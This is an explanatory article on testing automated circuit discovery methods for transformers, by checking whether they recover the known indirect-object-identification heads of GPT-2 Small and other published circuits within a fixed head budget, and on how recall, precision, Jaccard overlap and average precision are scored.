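# Testing circuit discovery methods by whether they recover known attention heads on a fixed budget

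## What is a circuit, and how can a method for finding one be tested?

A circuit is a small subset of a neural network's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out one particular behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out from a trained network's internal computations how it arrives at an output. According to Yao and Prakash's course notes, *Circuit Discovery* (2024), most researchers studied single features or neurons until 2022, when a few groups began to trace whole circuits from input to output. These groups worked by hand, but others have since written algorithms that search for circuits automatically, which raises the question of how to tell whether an algorithm has found the right components.

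One way to test a circuit discovery method is to take a behaviour whose circuit researchers have already worked out, let the method choose a fixed number of components, and count how many of the known ones it chose. Understanding this test requires knowing what the components are and what kind of experiment shows that one of them matters.

### Components and connections

These models are transformers, the design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Tokens with higher logits are assigned higher probabilities.

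Later circuit research builds on the description of such a model's internals in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its place in the text. Every layer takes the current vector as input ("reads" it) and adds its output to the vector ("writes" to it). At any depth the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and the model computes its logits from the final sum.

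A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The heads work in parallel, and each takes information from the residual stream of one token and adds it to the stream of another. A head computes a query at the receiving position, and a key and a value at each position it could take information from. How well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets, and the values supply the content. The MLP then processes each position separately. Much circuit research concentrates on attention heads because only they move information between tokens.

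GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers have studied its circuits more than those of any other model. They write a head as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Researchers define a circuit by treating the model as a graph. A node is a component, here a head or an MLP, and an edge is the path by which one node's output reaches another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Because the residual stream is a sum, whatever a head in layer 2 adds is still part of the input to layer 11, so every node has an edge to every node downstream of it.

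GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) report in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. By the usual convention, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) sets out, a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, so three edges run from each earlier node to each head. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. Most of these edges connect one head to another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) counts 28,512 possible head-to-head edges.

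### Patching, with one pair of sentences

Wang and colleagues chose a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 Small reliably follows the simple rule of picking the name that appears only once.

The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Some components raise the logits of names in general, because a name fits the sentence. They raise both logits alike, so subtracting cancels their effect and leaves a measure of the choice between the two names.

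The sentence above is the clean prompt. A corrupted prompt is a matched sentence with a different right answer. Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, changes a single word, the name of the giver: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" should end in "John". Now suppose an experimenter wants to know whether head 9.6 matters for the choice. Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out, takes three runs of the model:

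1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations, meaning the numbers that each component outputs.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still as "Mary" minus "John". It will now be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of 9.6 with the stored clean one. Everything after 9.6 is free to change in response. Record the logit difference once more.

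The result goes on a scale on which 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 that it brought back the clean behaviour in full:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4. The patched run is 2.1 above the corrupted run, and the clean run is 7 above it, so the effect is 2.1/7, or 0.3. Patching this one head out of 144 moves the model three tenths of the way from "John" to "Mary". Repeating step 3 for every head gives each one a score.

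A large effect means that the head's output carries, or depends on, whatever differs between the two prompts, which in this pair is the identity of the repeated name. Patching cannot detect anything that both prompts share, so a head that only signals that a name should come next will score near zero, even if the model could not do the task without it. Other corruptions reveal heads that respond to other differences. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which removes the repetition and leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

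The logit difference has its own weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. It increases when the right name's logit rises or the wrong name's logit falls. The model strongly favours the wrong name on a corrupted prompt, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that name's logit and appear to restore the behaviour. They advise checking the two logits separately.

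An experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted one. Restoring a clean activation (denoising) tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one (noising) tests whether the behaviour persists without the clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that the two tests can identify different components. Suppose a head C works only if it receives the right input from both A and B. Restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B still supplies the corrupted value, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, but corrupting A alone does no harm, because B still supplies the right input. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that contribute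 to the behaviour. The second case occurs in the IOI circuit, where backup heads take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name.

Inserting a corrupted activation is one form of ablation, which means replacing a component's output to see what is lost. The crudest form sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant, and zero is an arbitrary replacement for it. They instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name it is.

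### Why automate the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a common routine that researchers had used to find circuits. They pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, and decide how finely to divide the model. Then they patch its parts, usually working backwards from the output, and discard those that don't matter. In the IOI work, the researchers also had to look at what the heads attended to at each backward step and design experiments to test a guess about their function. Conmy and colleagues call this dependence on human inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still gives the time the work takes as the reason for automating it.

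Computing time is another difficulty, because every patch needs its own run of the model on every prompt. This is trivial for 144 heads, but testing 32,491 edges on 500 prompts, the number Zhang and Nanda used for IOI, takes more than 16 million runs. Finding the word at which an edge matters also requires a graph with a copy of each node at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* counts roughly 590,000 edges in such a graph for an IOI sentence in GPT-2 Small, and more than 25 million in Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

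The algorithms automate the patching stage. Some use gradients to estimate the effect of all patches at once. Others remove edges one at a time, or train a mask that switches components off. People still choose the prompts and the measure, and usually have to explain what the remaining components do.

### Two ways of checking a result

Conmy and colleagues want a circuit discovery algorithm to find the subgraph that implements the behaviour and to leave out components that play no part in it. Researchers cannot directly observe whether an algorithm has done either in a model that nobody designed by hand, so they rely on two indirect checks.

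One is faithfulness: how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. Hanna and colleagues define it at the level of edges. Normally the input to a node *v* is the sum of the outputs of all nodes *u* upstream of it. To test a circuit, they give every edge *e* a switch *i*, set to 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and to 0 if it does not, and compute

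$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big]$$

where *z* is the node's output in the current run and *z′* its output on the corrupted prompt. Edges in the circuit pass on the live signal and all others pass on the corrupted one. If the logit difference stays close to that of the untouched model, the circuit is faithful.

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by keeping its 26 heads, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages, and leaving the MLPs unchanged. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance.

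A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation used to measure it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), who built the software library *CircuitKIT*, cite work by Miller and colleagues in which changing the ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods. A circuit with parts missing can also score well. When Wang and colleagues removed the backup heads from their circuit, along with some heads that push against the right answer, the gap to the full model shrank from 0.46 to 0.1, so the circuit scored as more faithful even though it was a poorer account of the mechanism.

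The other check is recovery, which measures whether the circuit contains the heads that earlier work identified. In one such test, Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 Small one by one on IOI sentences and flagged each head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they flagged was in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But patching with the logit difference flagged only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, which are arguably the core of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda concluded that a simple sweep could not replace the detailed manual work.

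Measuring recovery relies on the earlier list of heads being correct, and the people who compiled it can make mistakes. High recovery also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared two gradient-based methods whose circuits both overlapped heavily with reference circuits, and found that one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than the other's. They concluded that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. The IOI figures suggest that faithfulness doesn't guarantee high recovery either, so a method's score on one check is a poor guide to its score on the other.

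Both checks are uninformative without a limit on circuit size. An algorithm that returns all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small finds every known head. Its circuit is also perfectly faithful, because setting every switch in the formula to 1 gives the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a circuit that achieves 80% of the performance with 1% of the components to one that achieves 90% with 10%, and the same reasoning applies to recovering known heads. Comparing methods also requires a limit, because many have a setting that controls circuit size, and a method could look better only because its setting allowed a larger circuit.

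The test therefore sets a fixed head budget, *K*. Each method ranks the heads and may return at most its top *K*. The budget limits the number of heads returned, not the computing time. It penalizes wrong choices, since each head that does not belong takes a place that a known head could have had.

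## Which attention heads are already known, and how firm are the lists?

Researchers most often use the list of 26 known heads that Wang and colleagues compiled in 2022 for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Shorter lists, also from before 2025, exist for a handful of other behaviours. A recovery test uses such a list as its answer key, so its results depend on how the researchers decided which heads to include.

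### Path patching

Activation patching has a drawback for tracing a circuit. Replacing a head's output changes everything downstream of it, so a large effect doesn't reveal whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. It measures how a sender head affects a chosen receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads. The original prompt is an IOI sentence, and the replacement is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The procedure has three steps:

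1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but take the sender's output from the three-name prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Only the MLPs and the rescaling steps between layers can react. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more without those restrictions, but give the receiver the recorded value. Measure the logit difference.

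If the logit difference drops, the sender was giving the receiver something needed for the task. Wang and colleagues tested every head this way, starting at the logits and working backwards, and averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### How the search reached 26 heads

With the final residual stream as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as helping. At the last word of the prompt, they attend mostly to the right name. To test whether these heads copy the name, Wang and colleagues passed names directly through each head's weights and checked which tokens came out. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. They called heads 10.7 and 11.10 negative name movers because these lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate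 that negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces the loss when a prediction is wrong.

The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 mattered here. Patching them made the name movers attend more to the subject, the name that appears twice, so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads. These heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where it stands in the sentence. The position signal matters more. Inverting it alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting the name signal alone took it only to 1.77.

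S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second mention of the subject, so the researchers looked for heads that supply their values at that word. They found two duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, and two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9. By patching the S-inhibition heads' keys, they found three more heads with blurrier attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which they labelled "fuzzy". They traced the induction heads' keys to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

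Wang and colleagues found one class, the backup name movers, while checking for missing heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the first patching experiment on the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over the copying. They kept eight of these as backup name movers.

The table gives the full list. "Subject" means the repeated name, and the last column gives the word at which each class of heads acts.

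| Class | Heads | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the subject's first mention |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | subject's second mention |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | subject's second mention |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | last word |

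The correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". At "went", the previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads also point to the first "John", but they do so by attending to "went", where "John" was recorded as the preceding word. At "to", the S-inhibition heads read this information from the second "John" and pass it to the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" instead of either "John" and copy it to the output. The negative name movers make "Mary" somewhat less likely, but not enough to change the answer.

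### How well the list passed its own tests

Besides faithfulness, on which the circuit scored 87%, Wang and colleagues tested the 26 heads for completeness and minimality. Completeness is the more demanding test. If the circuit *C* contains everything that the model *M* uses for the task, then removing the same set of heads *K* from both should leave them performing alike. With *F* as the average logit difference, the gap

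$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of *K*. It was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst case, adding heads to *K* one at a time to widen the gap, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9. Without those five heads the model and the circuit behave very differently, so the model must have other components that do part of the work.

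Minimality requires every head on the list to be necessary. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference enough once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was 1% of the original logit difference, and some barely exceeded it. With the other two duplicate-token heads removed, removing head 0.1 cut the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 cut it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative name movers had been removed.

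The evidence is therefore uneven. It is good for the name movers and for several early heads, which behave as described even outside the task. On repeated sequences of random tokens, 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 0.1 and 3.0 are among the top three at attending to a token's earlier occurrence. The fuzzy head 0.10 didn't show up on that test. The list also leaves out MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them made the model prefer the wrong name.

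### Shorter lists for other behaviours

**Greater-Than.** In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. Using path patching, they found a circuit of MLPs 8 to 11 and seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) that kept 89.5% of the model's performance. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence and the MLPs do the comparison, so a test that counts only heads leaves out the part of the circuit that computes "greater than". The main text lists heads 7.10 and 8.11, but figure captions that illustrate the circuit's heads list 7.11 and 8.10, so anyone who turns the paper into an answer key has to choose between them.

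Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) described the docstring circuit in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*. They studied a much smaller model, with 32 heads and no MLPs. The prompt is a Python function followed by a description of its first few arguments, and the model has to name the next one. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used eight heads as the reference: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. This reference is weaker than the IOI list because Heimersheim and Janiak reported that their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance. Their post also didn't specify some token positions. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the AutoCircuit library, the programmer who coded the circuit filled these in by including every position within a range.

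**Three-letter acronyms.** Given "The Chief Executive Officer", GPT-2 Small should produce "CEO". *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) used invented acronyms, which the model couldn't have memorised, and found a circuit of eight heads. Four "letter movers" (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) copy the right capital letter. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token, and 5.8 passes their information on. With all other heads ablated, these eight matched the full model or did slightly better. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) uses this circuit alongside IOI as a known circuit to recover. The two tests are far from independent, because five of the eight acronym heads (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) are also on the IOI list.

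In the Colored Objects task, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Small does this badly, so Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used GPT-2 Medium and first reproduced the IOI circuit there. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. The main difference was that the Colored Objects circuit had three "content gatherer" heads, which direct the mover heads towards the right colour, while the IOI circuit had three inhibition heads, which direct them away from the wrong name. The Colored Objects circuit also lacked IOI's negative mover head. Because these heads were found in GPT-2 Medium, their numbers can't be used as the known answers for GPT-2 Small.

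The published lists for the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small share two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, which are induction heads in the IOI circuit. They share a third, 8.10, if the figure captions in the Greater-Than paper are right about it. Merullo and colleagues, however, present Greater-Than as a contrast to IOI, with essentially no overlap between the two circuits.

### What membership depends on

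A backup name mover contributes little to the answer in the intact model, so a method that measures effects only there is unlikely to select one. The class is also loosely defined. Wang and colleagues included heads with an effect above 2% that belonged to no other class. They called this cutoff arbitrary but noted that the exact choice made little difference to the circuit. Of the eight heads, four resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, 11.2 favours the wrong name, and 9.7 suppresses the name it attends to. "Backup" describes a head's role only in this task, as 10.10 is a backup for IOI but one of the main letter movers for acronyms.

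The IOI circuit consists of heads at particular token positions. It includes 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads (18%), but only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. Counting whole heads can hide gaps in the circuit, as Zhang and colleagues show using the rare prompts on which the model picks the wrong name (225 of 26,000 in their final test). The 26-head circuit made the same mistake on only 14% of these prompts. Adding 63 more combinations of head and position raised this to 75%, while the circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Similar random additions reached between 17% and 41%, so the larger circuit size explains only part of the gain. The 2022 list therefore describes fairly well how the model succeeds at the task, but poorly how it fails. The useful additions included heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10 at the correct name. Two of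 these, 0.1 and 0.10, were already on the list, but only for their work at the subject's second mention.

The lists also come from narrow sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates in which only one of the two names repeats. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts. One kind inserts "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink. An algorithm that removes every repeated name should fail on these prompts, because both names repeat and none remains. But the circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. When "Mary" appeared three times, the circuit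 scored 3.17 and the model 1.23.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers isolate a circuit. The duplicate-token and induction heads stay active only at the second "John", and ablation removes their output everywhere else. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal about John and none about Mary, which is enough to identify Mary as the answer. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". They also searched for new circuits on the altered prompts and found all the same heads, with some extra connections. The list of heads therefore held up better than the explanation of what they do together.

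The Greater-Than circuit is less stable across prompts. On a plain list of rising years, the original circuit recovered only 67.8% of the model's performance, and Hanna, Liu and Variengien had to add an MLP and two heads to reach 90.3%.

The IOI list is a weaker test when the discovery method is itself a language model, because the model could recall the published list and score well without running any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which a model names the main IOI head classes and then tries to recall the layer and head numbers "from the research".

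### Why some studies count fewer than 26

Studies that use the IOI list don't always score against all of it. Zhang and colleagues keep all 26 heads, each at its own position. Seth and colleagues compare whole heads with six of the seven classes and do not name the two negative name movers, which leaves 24. Omitting these two is defensible if the aim is to find heads that support the behaviour, since they work against it. But they still affect the output, so a method that ranks heads by the size of their effect in either direction would be right to return them.

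If the answer key includes the backup heads, it tests whether a method finds everything the model could use for the task, not just what the model normally uses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of how models compensate for removed heads, uses the eight backups as a separate answer key. It gives the method the primary heads in advance, and the method has to find the backups.

Dropping the backups from the full list leaves 18 heads, and dropping the negative name movers as well leaves 16. The choice of list can greatly change a method's score. A method that finds 12 of those 16 heads and none of the others recovers 75% of the shorter list but only 46% of the full one.

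## How is recovery on a fixed head budget scored?

The 75% and 46% in the last example are both values of recall, the share of the reference heads that a method finds. Researchers also use precision and Jaccard overlap, and all three measures come from the same few counts. Let *R* be the number of reference heads, *K* the budget, and *h* the number of hits, meaning reference heads among the method's top *K* choices. Then

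$$\text{recall@}K = \frac{h}{R}, \qquad \text{precision@}K = \frac{h}{K}, \qquad J = \frac{h}{R + K - h}$$

Precision is the share of the method's choices that are right. Jaccard overlap, *J*, is the number of heads in both sets, *h*, divided by the number in either set, *R* + *K* − *h*. The denominator subtracts *h* because adding *R* and *K* counts the shared heads twice.

For a given *R* and *K*, all three measures rise with *h*, so they rank methods in the same order. If the budget equals the length of the list, recall and precision are both *h/K*, and the Jaccard overlap becomes

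$$J = \frac{h}{2K - h}$$

If a method picks 15 heads and 9 of them are among the 15 reference heads, its recall is 0.6 and its Jaccard overlap is 9/21, or 0.43. Seth and colleagues ran a test of this size and reported both measures. For every pair of values in their table, the overlap can be calculated from the recall, so the Jaccard column adds no information. It also makes the methods look worse, because a method that finds half the reference heads has an overlap of only a third.

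### The best possible score and the chance score

When the budget *K* is smaller than the number of reference heads *R*, recall cannot exceed *K/R*. With 26 reference heads and *K* = 10, the maximum is 10/26, or 0.385. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small against the 26-head IOI list, and two methods reached this maximum with ten correct choices out of ten. Their precision was 1, but the budget limited their recall to 0.385. Dividing the number of correct choices, *h*, by the smaller of *K* and *R* makes the maximum score 1 for any budget.

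The lower end of the scale depends on *N*, the number of candidates that compete for the slots. Random choice finds *KR/N* reference heads on average, which corresponds to a recall of *K/N* and a precision of *R/N*. Seth and colleagues had 156 candidates (144 heads and 12 MLPs), 15 reference heads and 15 slots, so random choice would find 15 × 15/156, or about 1.4 heads. The probability of at least *h* hits follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

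$$P(H \ge h) = \sum_{i=h}^{\min(K,R)} \frac{\binom{R}{i}\binom{N-R}{K-i}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

Each term is the share of all possible draws that contain exactly *i* reference heads. In this test, random choice finds at least two reference heads 44% of the time, so finding two is no evidence that a method works. It finds at least four 4% of the time and at least five 0.7% of the time. The probability of finding nine or more is about one in six million, which is too unlikely to attribute to luck.

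Beating random choice is only weak evidence that a method works, because known heads cluster in certain layers. Of the 26 IOI heads, 13 are in the last three layers, which contain only 36 of the model's 144 heads. Picking ten heads at random from those layers finds 3.6 reference heads on average, compared with 1.8 when picking from the whole model. A method that gave higher scores to heads in later layers on every task would therefore beat chance without detecting anything about IOI. A stricter baseline would draw its random heads from the same layers as the method's choices.

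### Which components compete for the slots

Seth and colleagues' 15 reference components are all heads, but methods can also select MLPs, and each MLP selected counts as a wrong choice. One method filled 12 of its 15 slots with MLPs, so its recall could not have exceeded 3/15, or 0.2. Those MLPs may still have been good choices, since GPT-2 Small needs MLPs for the task even though the IOI list omits them.

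Ranking heads separately from MLPs avoids the problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues count each MLP as two units, for a total of 168, but they compare only the ranking of the 144 heads with the IOI list. Correcting for chance would not have the same effect, because removing the MLPs from Seth and colleagues' pool raises the expected number of random hits only from 1.44 to 1.56. The slots that MLPs take up have a larger effect, and their number varies by method.

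Some methods can also score the individual neurons inside heads and MLPs. In Llama-3.2-1B, Seth and colleagues count 528 heads and MLPs but 1,179,648 units at the neuron level. Fifteen neuron-level units could belong to one head, so an experimenter has to combine the unit scores into a score for each head before applying a head budget. Adding the unit scores favours heads with many small contributions, while taking the largest favours heads with a single strong one.

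### Sign, edges and positions

Patching gives a head a positive score if it supports the right answer and a negative score if it works against that answer. Ranking by signed score therefore puts the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, near the bottom, while ranking by absolute value can put them near the top. If the full IOI list is the answer key, a signed ranking is likely to miss both heads at any practical budget.

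If the key leaves them out, as Seth and colleagues' key does, the absolute ranking scores lower instead. A method that returns both of them and 13 correct heads scores 13/15, or 0.87. That key lists only 15 of the 24 heads in its six classes, so a method gets no credit for returning any of the other nine.

The order of operations matters as well. Conmy and colleagues adapted a pruning method called Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. With *s* as a head's estimated effect on one of *n* prompts, the two possible scores are

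$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right|$$

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. HISP gives this head a score of 1 because it takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. Averaging first would give a score of 0 because the positive and negative effects cancel.

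Many methods score edges, so their scores have to be converted into head scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add up the absolute scores of all edges that enter or leave a head. In the 32,491-edge graph of GPT-2 Small, this treats the layers about equally, because every head has between 412 and 434 edges. Adding up only the outgoing edges would treat the layers unequally, because a head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges and a head in layer 11 has two. Small errors in hundreds of edge scores could then lift an early head above a late one. Another option is to rank each head by its strongest edge alone, so that one important connection is enough for a high rank.

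Token positions also affect what counts as a hit. The IOI reference in Zhang, Geng and colleagues' *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* includes each head only at the position where its class acts. For 0.10, that position is the subject's second mention. If a method selects 0.10 for what it does at the correct name, the choice counts as a hit in a test of whole heads but a miss in a test of combinations of head and position. Testing combinations also makes lucky hits much rarer. With 26 slots, random choice finds 4.7 whole heads on average, but only about 0.3 of the 26 combinations.

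### One budget or many

A single *K* can hide large differences. The two methods that tied at *K* = 10 in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' test separated between *K* = 15 and *K* = 50, where one of them found induction and duplicate-token heads that the other ranked lower. The researchers detected this by calculating recall and precision at every budget from 1 to 144. They summarized the result as average precision:

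$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{precision@}k \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the candidate at rank } k \text{ is a reference head}]$$

The last factor is 1 for a reference head and 0 for any other, so the formula averages the precision at the ranks where the reference heads appear. Suppose there are three reference heads and a method ranks them first, second and fifth. The precision at those ranks is 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87. If the third head comes 50th instead, the average falls to 0.69, although recall at *K* = 2 stays the same. Ranking the 144 heads at random gives a score of about 0.18 against the IOI list.

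Testing several budgets helps less if all of them are large. Zheng and colleagues report the share of the IOI circuit that each method recovers with 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes. Their graph must divide GPT-2 Small more finely than into its 156 heads and MLPs, because the largest budget exceeds that total, and the chance level depends on how finely. With only 156 candidates, random choice would recover 32% of the circuit at a budget of 50, 64% at 100 and 96% at 150.

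Conmy and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve in 2023. It plots recall, under the name "true-positive rate", against the false-positive rate, which is the share of components outside the reference circuit that the method wrongly includes:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{K - h}{N - R}$$

Each setting of a method gives one point, and moving from strict to lenient settings traces the curve. The area under the curve is 1 if all the reference components rank above all the non-reference ones, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

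Conmy and colleagues applied the area under the ROC curve mainly to edges, which makes errors look small. Their IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the model's total. A method that returned all 1,041 and as many wrong ones would have a false-positive rate of only 3.3%, although half its choices were wrong. The area also gives weight to circuits that include most of the model, which nobody would use as an explanation. It also depends on whether edges or nodes are scored. In one comparison on IOI, the area for HISP was 0.79 for edges and 0.67 for nodes.

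### Methods that set their own circuit size

A fixed budget suits methods that rank every component. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, instead removes edges that barely affect the output and returns the rest. The number of edges it returns depends on a threshold, and those edges have no built-in order.

One way to fix the budget is to use the size of ACDC's circuit for both methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) truncates the ranking from EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, to that size and reports the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits' edges. This overlap measures agreement between the methods, but comparing each circuit with a list of known heads would measure recovery.

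An experimenter can also vary the method's setting until the circuit has the desired size. This takes repeated runs, and there may be no setting that gives exactly *K* heads. Zhang, Geng and colleagues trained masks for Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges, at a range of target sizes with three random seeds. Circuits from separate runs need not be nested, so a head in the 10-head circuit may be missing from the 20-head one, which cannot happen when both come from a single ranking.

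Seth and colleagues took a more drastic approach and projected ACDC's edges onto a fixed number of nodes. They attribute ACDC's poor score to the projection, not to the search itself. ACDC's 15 choices included every head in layer 10, which looks more like a side effect of how the projection ordered the nodes than a finding about IOI. Low recall under this procedure is therefore weak evidence against ACDC.

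The opposite problem arises if a method returns fewer than *K* heads. Suppose the budget is 15 and the method returns eight heads, all correct. Its precision is 0.53 if we divide by the budget, and 1 if we divide by the number of heads returned. Dividing by the budget penalizes the method for stopping early, even if the remaining slots would have gone to wrong heads.

### What makes two scores comparable

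Three recent tests on IOI in GPT-2 Small differ in almost every respect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) scores methods against the 20 heads with the largest effects under activation patching. This measures how well a faster method reproduces activation patching, so a high score doesn't show that the method found the heads on the manual list.

| Test | Reference heads | Candidates | *K* | Highest possible recall | Recall by chance |
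|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues | 15, from the manual list | 156 heads and MLPs | 15 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, at *K* = 10 | 26, the full manual list | 144 heads | 10 | 0.385 | 0.07 |
| *When Attribution Patching Lies* | 20, from activation patching | 144 heads | 20 | 1 | 0.14 |

A recall of 0.38 would be almost perfect in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' test, but in either of the other tests it would mean that a method missed most of the heads.

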